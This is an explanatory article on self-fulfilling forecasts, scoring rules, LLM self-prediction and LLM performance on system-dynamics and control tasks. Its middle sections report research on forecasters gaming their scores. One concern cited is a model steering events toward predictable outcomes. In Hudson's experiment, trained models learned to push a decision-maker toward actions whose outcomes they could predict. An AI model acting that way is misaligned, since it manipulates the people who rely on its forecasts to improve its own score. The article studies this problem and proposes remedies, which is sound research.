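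Some loops have no fixed point, so every forecast is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the announced probability of many cases exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and without it cases always multiply, so a forecast above one half makes the true probability 0 and any other forecast makes it 1.

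The example depends on the jump at one half, because a continuous f always has at least one fixed point. But repeated correction can still fail to reach a fixed point if f is too steep. If every extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the true probability by more than one point, each correction overshoots by more than the last, as in the tank when k exceeds 2.

### Why accuracy can reward a false forecast

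A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The standard theory assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome.

One proper rule is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value for the bank is

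(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second how uncertain the event is. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first, but the bank's forecaster can influence both.

| Announced p | True probability f(p) | (f(p) − p)² | f(p)(1 − f(p)) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
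| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The two terms add up to 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is largest at p = 0.5. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability of a run therefore gets the worst score, while announcing that a run is impossible and announcing that it is certain tie for the best. Both announcements are wrong by ten percentage points, but they make the event easier to predict. Because they tie, a forecaster that optimizes only its score has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

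Language models train on the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. False certainty gets an infinite loss, but the honest forecast still doesn't minimize the expected loss here. The best forecast for this bank is just under 0.04 (or, equally, just over 0.96), with an expected loss of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the honest forecast of 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is general. In their setting, the expert knows f but the person asking doesn't, and the expert reports whichever forecast maximises the expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a loop in which that probability is the only fixed point but some other forecast has a higher expected score.

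The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, so the expert can choose among honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that scoring rules generally favour the extreme ones. If the forecast's influence then weakens very slightly, only one forecast remains exactly honest, but the extreme forecast is still nearly true and still scores better. The researchers also prove that for loops drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one strictly between 0 and 1.

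The distortion can be larger when the forecast affects the event more strongly. For the Brier loss and two outcomes, their result implies that the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half the slope of f. Suppose only a few readers react, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is then 0.125, but announcing 0 scores better, with a loss of 0.100 against 0.109. The event then has a probability of 0.1, so the forecast is off by 0.1, the most the result allows. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random loops, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. Real loops aren't random matrices, so this average is only a rough guide to them.

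Better rules are possible in special cases. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found the incentive to manipulate in a model with two outcomes, and built a simple class of rules that removes it in that model. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rule makes the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability. For example, a human expert might be paid millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They also prove that with three outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest.

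Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast by an estimate of its gap from the true probability. For the bank, this would mean counting only the first term of the Brier loss, which is zero at 0.5. But we observe only whether a run happened, not f(p), and a single outcome isn't enough to estimate the squared gap without bias. Two similar but independent banks with the same published forecast would be enough, because we could multiply the two differences between outcome and forecast.

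Another solution is to change how the forecaster learns. It can hold the resulting probability fixed, find the best forecast for it, publish that forecast, observe the new probability and repeat. This is the slow correction from 0.1 towards 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. These procedures never compare the scores of different self-fulfilling forecasts, so which one they reach depends on where they start.

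### What historical text leaves undecided

A forecaster announces 0 for the bank only if it takes its own influence into account and is trying to get a good score. It isn't obvious that pre-training produces such a forecaster.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on historical data gives a model no incentive either to account for the influence of its predictions or to ignore it. The model's predictions never influenced its training text, so training never rewarded it for allowing for such an influence. Nor did training penalise it for doing so, because the text contains no case in which its prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. A model with a perfect record on old data might announce 0, 0.1 or 0.5 for the bank, depending on how it generalises, that is, how it extends what it learned to a situation unlike its training.

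Pre-training text contains reasoning about predictions that a model could extend. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people take their own and others' predictions into account when they write about the future. They worry most about a model that uses its forecast to steer the outcome, for instance by searching for a self-consistent prediction. In their example, people trade on the forecasts of a model trained on old stock prices and news articles. The model predicts a decline, its users sell, and the price declines. Everyone holding the stock would prefer it to rise, but each of them is better off selling after hearing that it will fall, so a bad self-consistent prediction can persist even when everyone can see that it is bad.

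Yet a forecast that isn't self-consistent misleads its readers. For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, though they grant that a very capable system would ideally not think about influencing the world at all. The two positions are compatible. In the bank-run function with three fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally honest and have the same expected Brier loss, so accuracy gives no reason to choose the forecast that makes the bank safer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might choose among such forecasts by how predictable they make the world.

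They consider asking only for forecasts that can't affect anything, such as what would happen if nobody read the model's output. For the bank, the answer would be 0.1, which is correct until the newspaper prints it. They are generally pessimistic about this approach, partly because other AI systems might predict the output and act on it even if no person reads it. Asking about the past avoids direct influence but does little to help somebody decide whether to withdraw money tomorrow.

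Post-training doesn't necessarily settle the question either. If developers reward a model for forecasting events whose outcomes are already known, the forecasts still can't change those outcomes. An incentive to influence outcomes arises when people act on the forecasts before the resulting event determines the reward. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways models could come to influence outcomes through their forecasts. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or economic competition might favour models whose forecasts make themselves true.

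### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

Boeken and colleagues recover a correct forecast for the epidemic by making it conditional on the government's decision. The forecaster gives the probability of many cases as 0 if the government imposes distancing and 1 if it doesn't. Both remain correct whatever the government decides after reading them. The method works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome.

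Even then, ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward the correct forecast. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A manager wants a certain result, which has a probability of 0.5 under one plan and 0.25 under another. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the manager chooses the better plan, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the better plan a probability of 0.2 but truthfully gives the other 0.25, the manager chooses the worse plan. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56, and the false forecast is never tested because the better plan is not carried out.

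Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. For each plan, the manager believes the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster tells the lie and the other is honest, the manager still chooses the better plan and the liar ends up 0.22 behind. If both lie, each gets zero, and either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster no longer gains by making the result more predictable, because that raises its rival's score just as much.

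This guarantee holds only if all the forecasters know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing only its own report. The listed plans must also cover the ways forecasts affect the result. They don't if, for example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose and the forecasts can also influence what the professor orders there. The rule ensures that the manager picks the best plan, but forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about plans the manager doesn't choose.

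Hudson tested the idea by training models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training signal included the effect of the forecasts on the decision-maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the action actually taken, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, both the accuracy across all actions and the benefit kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version removed it faster than training without the incentive to manipulate.

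Forecasts changed outcomes in this experiment, but the experiment didn't involve language models. It also didn't test the generalisation that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because the feedback loop was part of the training.

### Telling models about self-reinforcing markets

In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) tested whether language models forecast a market better after learning that it feeds back on itself. The financier George Soros called this feedback reflexivity. Investors act on their beliefs about companies, their trades move prices, and the prices change the companies' real prospects, for example by making it easier to raise capital.

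Park asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to forecast whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise or fall over the next month. The test covered 144 months, half from the dot-com bubble of 1996–2001 and half from the period around the financial crisis, 2004–2009. For each forecast, the models received either the previous 36 or 60 months of data. Park removed the dates and rescaled the figures to make it harder for the models to recall what had happened.

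Every prompt described the stages of a boom and a bust. The simplest gave only prices, the next added company earnings, and the third also explained reflexivity. The fullest also explained how reflexivity operates at each stage. The table shows how often the models got the direction right with the simplest and fullest prompts.

| Model | 36 months, simplest | 36 months, fullest | 60 months, simplest | 60 months, fullest |
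|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% | 56.9% | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 56.9% | 54.9% | 59.0% |

Accuracy across all four prompts also ranges from 50.7 to 59.0 per cent. Park concludes that the theory helps some models more than others, and that the variation isn't noise. But each accuracy is measured over 144 months, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The largest gain in the table is GPT-5's with 60 months of data. The theory helped it predict nine more months correctly, but with 36 months of data it got six fewer right than it did without the theory.

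Testing two prompts on the same months can compare them more precisely than testing them on separate samples. However, the experiment has 24 combinations of model, prompt and context length, so some would probably look good by luck. Park uses 50 per cent as the baseline, which a forecaster could beat by always answering "up" if the index rose in most months. By the study's measure of return relative to risk, no combination did as well as holding the index in the dot-com period.

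These forecasts could not affect the prices they predicted, because the last of those prices dated from 2009. The models had to predict a feedback loop that other people had created, using a finished record, much as in pre-training. Park leaves testing a prompt that presents the forecaster as a market participant for future work. It is hard to find experiments in which a language model's forecast affected the real event it predicted. The nearest substitutes are simulated markets whose prices depend on the models' forecasts.

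### Foreseeing one's own later outputs

A model inside a feedback loop often has to predict its own behavior. If it publishes a daily forecast for the bank, the chance of a run this week depends partly on what it will announce tomorrow. Pre-training text can't supply that announcement, just as it can't supply the model's own value of k for the tank.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked a model, for instance, what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran the prompt separately to find the correct answer. The models had to predict without reasoning in writing. Before being trained for the task, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from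 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after training on examples of its own behaviour.

To test whether the training had only taught GPT-4o facts about its behaviour that any other model could learn, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same kind of examples. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly only 36.6 per cent of the time. It predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

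They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of what it would do matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old 21.7 per cent. This matters for feedback loops because later training can change how a model acts, and its self-knowledge would soon be out of date if it didn't change too.

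The models succeeded only with short outputs. For example, they failed to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Learning to predict themselves also didn't consistently help them on less similar tasks, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate. For a model, predicting a week of its own bank forecasts is probably more like these failed tasks than like predicting the second character of its output.

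Binder and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of introspection, by which they mean a model's access to facts about itself that can't be derived from training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model might predict itself better than another model does simply because it is more similar to itself, and GPT-4o and Llama are quite different models.

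Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was acceptable. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity between models would predict. A second experiment, on word prediction, also found no sign of privileged access.

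These findings don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves, because Song and colleagues did not. A better test would train a second, nearly identical model on the first model's behaviour and check whether the first still predicts itself more accurately. For planning inside a loop, however, self-knowledge only has to be accurate enough, whether or not it is privileged.

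Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, report that models usually aren't very accurate at predicting their own responses without special training. In one of their tests, each model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to say which of several given words had been on its list. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 63 per cent. Ezra and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the guessing rate, but most of the given words weren't on the lists, so a model could have scored above 50 per cent by always answering no.

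The models also predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 questions, some about crime or other dangerous subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing. For nearly all the models, the most common mistake was to predict a refusal and then answer.

In the third test, the models ranked exam questions by how difficult they expected to find them. The larger models put around 70 per cent of pairs of questions in the right order. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 68.3 per cent on average, and comparable models without this ability scored 68.7 per cent. The reasoning models answered more of the exam questions correctly but were no better at predicting which ones they would find difficult. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

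Ezra and colleagues suggest that the limitation is fundamental, because a language model can't run itself internally to see what it would output. But an agent with the right software access could run a copy of its model on a hypothetical prompt, which is how Binder and colleagues obtained their correct answers. In the bank example, a copy could show what the model would announce tomorrow if half the deposits were gone, but not how many depositors would withdraw their money after reading a forecast of 0.5.

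## Describing feedback systems and working out how they behave

A bank run has several links. When a bank's reserves fall, depositors take fright and withdraw money, which lowers the reserves further. Meanwhile the central bank may see the fall and lend the bank money. A causal loop diagram shows such links as arrows from cause to effect, each with a sign. A plus means that the two quantities move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. The bank's diagram has five arrows:

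- reserves → fear (−)
- fear → withdrawals (+)
- withdrawals → reserves (−)
- reserves → emergency loans (−)
- emergency loans → reserves (+)

The first three arrows form a loop with two negative links. Lower reserves raise fear, fear raises withdrawals, and withdrawals lower the reserves further. Each negative link reverses the direction of the change, so two of them cancel out. A loop with an even number of negative links, including none, is therefore reinforcing, the usual term in these diagrams for positive feedback. The loop through the emergency loans has one negative link. A loop with an odd number of negative links counteracts the original change, which makes it balancing, or negative feedback.

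Whether the bank survives depends on which loop is stronger, and the signs can't settle that. Let x be the shortfall in the reserves. Suppose that fear causes daily withdrawals of a times the shortfall and that the central bank lends b times the shortfall:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a·x(t) − b·x(t)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, a shortfall of 100 million grows to 110 million and then 121 million. If the two values are swapped, it shrinks to 90 million and then 81 million. The diagram is the same in both cases, just as the tank's single balancing loop looks the same whether the gauge responds promptly or late. Finding the behaviour over time requires a simulation, which starts from equations, parameter values and a starting point and calculates one step after another.

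*Simulation and ChatGPT*, an early study, compared ChatGPT's forecasts from causal loop diagrams alone with the results of ordinary simulation. ChatGPT showed promise in understanding the structure of the models but had trouble with the finer points of their behaviour. Some of that trouble comes from the task itself, since a person given only the five arrows in the bank diagram would also have to guess.

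### Getting the loops out of a text

System dynamics (SD) is the field that builds simulations from stocks, flows and feedback loops. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested whether eleven language models could turn English sentences into signed links. They built the sentences from 56 gibberish nouns so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about a subject. Every sentence followed a pattern like "The more blims there are, the fewer tovs there are."

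Four of the 24 tests contained a single link, fourteen contained one loop of up to seven variables, and six contained up to five overlapping loops. A model failed a test if it missed a link, invented one or got a sign wrong. GPT-4.5-preview and o1 passed all 24 tests, GPT-4o-mini passed one, and the models passed just over half on average.

GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 tests, always by making the same mistake. When a sentence described a positive link in terms of decrease ("the less X, the fewer Y"), the model marked the link as negative. Schoenberg and colleagues note that this notation also confuses many students. By the sign rule, one such mistake turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one. Two in the same loop would cancel out, and the model would identify the loop type correctly by accident.

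A further 18 tests used real subjects, the American Revolution and road rage. The models had to explain each in terms of feedback while including certain variables or keeping to a minimum or maximum number of variables and loops. The scoring checked only whether the diagram met these requirements, so a poor account of the Revolution could pass. GPT-4.5-preview did best, with 15 passes, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with eight. Six of the tests required at least six or eight loops, and the eleven models produced too few in at least 40 of their 66 attempts at these tests.

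While building their software, the researchers also noticed that models tended to draw long chains of causes that never fed back into the rest of the system, so they strengthened the instructions to discourage this. The models may have learned this pattern from ordinary prose, where explanations usually go from cause to effect and stop there. A tendency to produce small diagrams may also explain it.

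### What newer models can do with a diagram or a set of equations

The same group has since extended its tests to cover equations and discussion. In *BEAMS*, Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) combined seven language models from Google and Anthropic with three programs. One draws causal loop diagrams, another writes models with stocks, flows and equations, and the third discusses an existing model. The table gives the lowest and highest share of tests passed.

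| Program and task | Tests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams: translate sentences into links | 24 | 83% | 100% |
| Diagrams: add links to an existing diagram | 8 | 63% | 100% |
| Diagrams: include the links experts think essential | 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Diagrams: follow instructions on size and content | 18 | 67% | 89% |
| Equations: translate sentences into links | 9 | 78% | 89% |
| Equations: add links to an existing model | 9 | 44% | 89% |
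| Equations: include the links experts think essential | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Equations: follow instructions on size and content | 18 | 33% | 67% |
| Equations: repair known errors | 7 | 0% | 43% |
| Discussion: explain a model's behaviour | 6 | 50% | 83% |
| Discussion: list the steps for building a model | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Discussion: find errors and suggest fixes | 7 | 71% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest across all the diagram tests, at 89 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, at 72 per cent. Scores on the equation tests were lower and closer together, from 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 63 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 94 per cent of the discussion tests, and Gemini 3 Flash passed 65 per cent.

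Metcalf and Schoenberg describe using invented nouns only in the tasks of translating sentences and adding links, so recall can least explain the results on those tasks, which are also among the best. The tests of expert knowledge use real situations, and the models did badly on the ones with diagrams. A model has to supply mechanisms that the background text may not state, and it fails if it omits one that experts consider essential or gives it the wrong sign. However, there are only three of these tests, so one more success would raise a model's score by 33 percentage points.

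Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, compared models that companies run in the cloud with open models running on a single desktop computer. This is not an independent check on *BEAMS*, because it uses the same 53 diagram tests and the cloud models that appear in both works have identical scores. Leitch describes the translation tests as passages about ecology, economics, public health and engineering, while *BEAMS* describes them as using gibberish nouns. The *BEAMS* description is more likely to be right, because it comes from the group that maintains the tests.

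A diagram passed only if its required elements matched the reference exactly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 47 of the 53 tests. Kimi K2.5, the best of the local models, passed 41, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 25, the fewest in the main comparison. Kimi nearly matched the cloud models at translating sentences, passing 23 of 24 tests, but it passed only one of the eight that involved extending an existing diagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 passed all eight.

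The local models failed these tests by dropping links that were already in the diagram and inventing others to close loops that the new text only hinted at. Schoenberg and colleagues had roughly the opposite problem, and had to discourage chains that never closed. Either mistake can ruin a simulation. For example, if the bank's diagram loses the arrow from loans to reserves, nothing opposes the run any more. Leitch warns that Kimi ran with a context of only 16,000 tokens and might have done better with more.

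Leitch reports results from the discussion tests only for local models. The best score for explaining feedback was 75 per cent, from a version of Kimi that had attempted only the simpler questions. Another version of Kimi and one of DeepSeek V3.2 scored 67 per cent. No local model passed more than half the tests on errors. The zeros are hard to interpret. A second version of DeepSeek V3.2, compressed differently and running on different software, scored zero on everything, including the model-building questions, where the first version had scored 100 per cent. The prompts about errors were 80,000 to 146,000 tokens long, and with some models the software ran out of graphics memory and crashed.

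### Explaining behaviour and repairing equations

A score of 83 per cent for explaining behaviour measures how well a model restates a finished analysis, not whether it can work out what a feedback system will do. The model receives the equations together with an analysis of which loops dominate and when. For the bank, this might show that the loop through fear dominates until the fifth day and the loop through the loans after that. To pass, the model's explanation has to restate all the expected facts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro managed in three of the six tests. A test of whether a model can work out the behaviour itself would leave out the analysis and require the model to say when the dominant loop changes.

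Finding an error is closer to real analysis, because the model has to notice that an equation can't be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the errors in all seven discussion tests, but the equation-writing program using the same model repaired none of them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the count fell from seven in discussion to three in repair. Gemma2 showed a similar gap when it worked out the right lever and then usually pulled another.

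However, the discussion program lets the language model answer in prose, while the repair program requires it to return a complex structured model. Metcalf and Schoenberg mention that language models tend to expand the scope of what they are working on. A language model may therefore diagnose the error correctly and still damage something else while fixing it. They suggest giving the discussion program's explanation to the repair program. If that closed most of the gap, the difficulty would lie mainly in locating the error while rewriting the structured model. Otherwise, the rewriting itself would be the more likely cause.

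They also found that the newest and most expensive models weren't consistently the best. They consider overthinking a plausible explanation but didn't test it.

### How people misjudge a stock

People also find some of these questions hard, even when there is no loop. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, asked students about the number of people in a department store. In one version, the students read how many people entered and left in each of twelve minutes. The first three columns below show this information, which the students received in sentences. The last two show the calculation.

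| Minute | Enter | Leave | Change | In store, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store is fullest around minute 7 and emptiest at the end. Finding the peak requires no addition, because the number of people inside rises as long as more enter than leave. Of the 59 graduate students who read the sentences, 47 per cent got the fullest minute right and 42 per cent the emptiest, even though answers one minute off counted as correct.

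An earlier group of 173 students, all of whom had taken calculus, saw a graph of people entering and leaving a store over thirty minutes. About 95 per cent could read off when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44 per cent could tell when the store was fullest and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake, made by 29 per cent, was to say the store was fullest when the net inflow was greatest, which would be minute 2 in the table. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow.

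People improved slowly when they were told their answers were wrong. Cronin and colleagues promised 32 undergraduates that they could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly. On the first try, 16 per cent identified the minute when the store was fullest. By the second try 28 per cent had done so, and by the sixth 81 per cent had. The rest still hadn't found the answer when the hour ended. Replacing the store with a bathtub in the problem didn't help, though only 13 people tried that version.

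A dissenting paper, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format*, argues that the way researchers set these tasks may have hidden what people understood. The version written in sentences is evidence against blaming the graphs alone. But all the versions used the same four questions, so the wording of those questions could still be part of the problem.

The concentration of greenhouse gases keeps rising until emissions drop to the rate at which nature removes the gases, but many adults believe it falls as soon as emissions do. The correlation heuristic behind this mistake is therefore presumably in language models' training text. The correct answer to the department-store task is also in print, so a model could give it from memory. Changing the numbers would guard against that. Published results for language models on the store questions are hard to find.

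The nearest comparison is *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, in which the course instructor marked the models' answers to two exams and compared them with the students'. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 scored above the class average on both, and DeepSeek scored close to it. The models were relatively strong at identifying stocks and flows, writing equations and interpreting behaviour in words. They were weaker at drawing how a quantity changes over time, which may be because they couldn't work out the change or because they drew it badly.

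### Keeping a running total

A model that reads the sentences about the store has to track a total that no sentence contains. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) studies the simplest form of this task. The model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and then has to choose which of two letters appeared more often, ignoring the rest. One can treat the difference between the two counts as a single stock that one letter fills and the other drains, so the model has to determine whether the stock ends above or below zero.

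Many current models can answer either directly or after "thinking" in writing. Thinking might produce the count, or the model might already have the count internally and thinking might only help it use the count in its answer. Selected reasoning traces suggest that thinking produces the count, since the models built up explicit counts in writing, but these traces can't show how common this is. If it is typical, a model that has to answer immediately about a tank or a store may not have the total available.

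MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) reports experiments by Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas in which small language models received a row of digits, such as 42135, and a list of instructions for moving them around, and had to predict the final order. The researchers used a method called probing to read information about the expected order from the network's internal activity. They also replaced parts of that activity with wrong information to see how the prediction changed.

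The models combined neighbouring instructions into groups, then combined the groups, instead of moving the digits one instruction at a time. This works because two rearrangements in a row equal a single rearrangement of the same five digits. Following eight instructions one at a time takes eight operations in a row. Combining them in pairs takes three rounds, which leave four combined moves, then two, then one.

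Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders, and then grouped the instructions as before. These models learned more slowly and did worse on long lists. Li attributes this to the models relying too much on a rule of thumb that they adopted early in training and then built into their later methods.

The same grouping would work for the tank. With k = 1.2 and a gauge that reads without delay, each step multiplies the deviation by −0.2, so two steps multiply it by 0.04 and four by 0.0016. A delayed gauge makes the arithmetic longer, because each step has to carry forward two levels instead of one, but the steps still combine into a simple rule. This is no longer true if the valve has a maximum opening, or if the bank's depositors panic only when reserves fall below a certain level. The combined rule then gets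 more complicated with each added step, and there may be no good alternative to calculating the steps in order.

Li and her colleagues trained their small models specifically on artificial data. Size made little difference, and they expect larger models to behave similarly, but that remains a prediction. Their prompts also contained the instructions from the start, whereas in a feedback loop the next move depends on the current state. The tank avoids this problem because its valve follows a fixed rule, so one can write the valve's response into each step. An operator who makes a new decision at every reading, as in the control tasks discussed later, can't combine the steps in advance.

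### Continuing a series of numbers

A model could also skip the equations and continue a feedback system's past readings. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, found LLaMA-2 surprisingly good at this without any extra training. One of their series came from the logistic map, a simple model of a population that limits its own growth:

x(t+1) = 3.9·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

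The variable x is the population as a share of the largest possible one. The factor x(t) is reinforcing and the factor 1 − x(t) is balancing. When the multiplier is 3.9, the result is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting value grow until two series have little in common. The researchers added a little random noise at each step, gave the model only the resulting numbers, and compared its probabilities for the next number with the true ones. The match improved steadily as the series got longer and was very close after 979 numbers. The model had also learned how the spread of likely values depended on the current one.

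The model is very unlikely to have recalled the series from its training data. A thousand three-digit numbers can form about 10^3000 different series, and the training text had only around 10^12 tokens. But at every step the model had the true history and had to predict only the next number, as in pre-training. To forecast further ahead, it would have to continue from its own predictions, and the logistic map quickly amplifies small errors. Without noise, series that start at 0.300 and 0.301 differ by less than 0.002 after one step. After eight steps they are at 0.58 and 0.48, and after eleven at 0.58 and 0.36.

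Good next-step predictions also don't prove that a model has found the equation. Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 with simple statistical methods that learn which values tend to follow which, and found that LLaMA-2's errors shrank in a similar way. Such a method can predict the logistic map well without any information about populations. If the map's parameter changed from 3.9 to 3.2, the method would fail until it had enough of the new series to learn from.

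In 2025, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this kind of transfer more generally. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, they developed a way to check whether a predictive system can apply what it learned in one domain to a slightly different one. In the examples they studied, the systems mostly could not. Anyone who wants to use a model to run the tank needs this kind of transfer, because giving the model control of the valve replaces the operator whose decisions shaped the earlier readings.

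## Controlling a physical process step by step

A language model can help control a machine by designing the controller or by being the controller. As a designer, it writes a rule once, and ordinary software applies that rule at every step. Engineers can test the rule in simulation and discard it if it fails. As the controller, the model reads the sensors and chooses every action itself, so each mistake changes the temperature or position it has to respond to next.

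*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) uses the term "Action Error" for the drop in performance that occurs when the actions of a network trained on stored data change the situations it meets. One model in the paper learned the behaviour of the process without bias but still got the size of the response wrong in use. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes an arrangement between designing a controller and controlling the process directly. The language model adjusts the settings of a standard controller based on how well it performs, and the controller still chooses the actions.

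That standard controller is usually a PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative). At every step it calculates the error e, the target minus the measured value, and sets its output to

u = Kp·e + Ki·(sum of past errors) + Kd·(change in e since the last step).

In a heated box that leaks, the proportional term alone would leave the temperature slightly too low, because the heater would switch off at the target while heat kept leaking out. The integral term grows until the heater replaces the lost heat, and the derivative term limits overshoot. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) traces the method to a 1922 paper by Minorsky, so explanations of it have had a century to accumulate in training text. But the right values of the three gains depend on the particular box.

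### Designing the controller

*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CoDyControlBench, a set of 132 simulated systems of masses, springs and dampers. Each system has between one and six moving parts, which either move separately or pull on one another. The damping, which slows the motion, ranges from light to heavy, and in some systems the springs change with time or position.

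The model was given the equations and a code template, and had to write a controller to bring every part to position 5 in a five-second simulation. It had three attempts and received performance figures or error messages after each. A design passed if every part stayed within 2 per cent of the target for the final second and never overshot it by more than 100 per cent.

| Model | All systems | Separate parts | Coupled parts | Heavy damping | Light damping |
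|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 95.8% | 91.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 81.9% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0% | 48.1% | 61.4% | 50.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1% | 55.6% | 47.5% | 48.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0% | 43.1% | 52.2% | 40.2% | 57.6% |

The number of moving parts mattered most. GPT-5.5's pass rate stayed above 88 per cent at every size, but Gemini's was 20.1 percentage points lower with six parts than with one, and GLM's was 25.7 points lower. The other three models passed less than 40 per cent of the time with five or six parts. Coupling made almost no difference on average.

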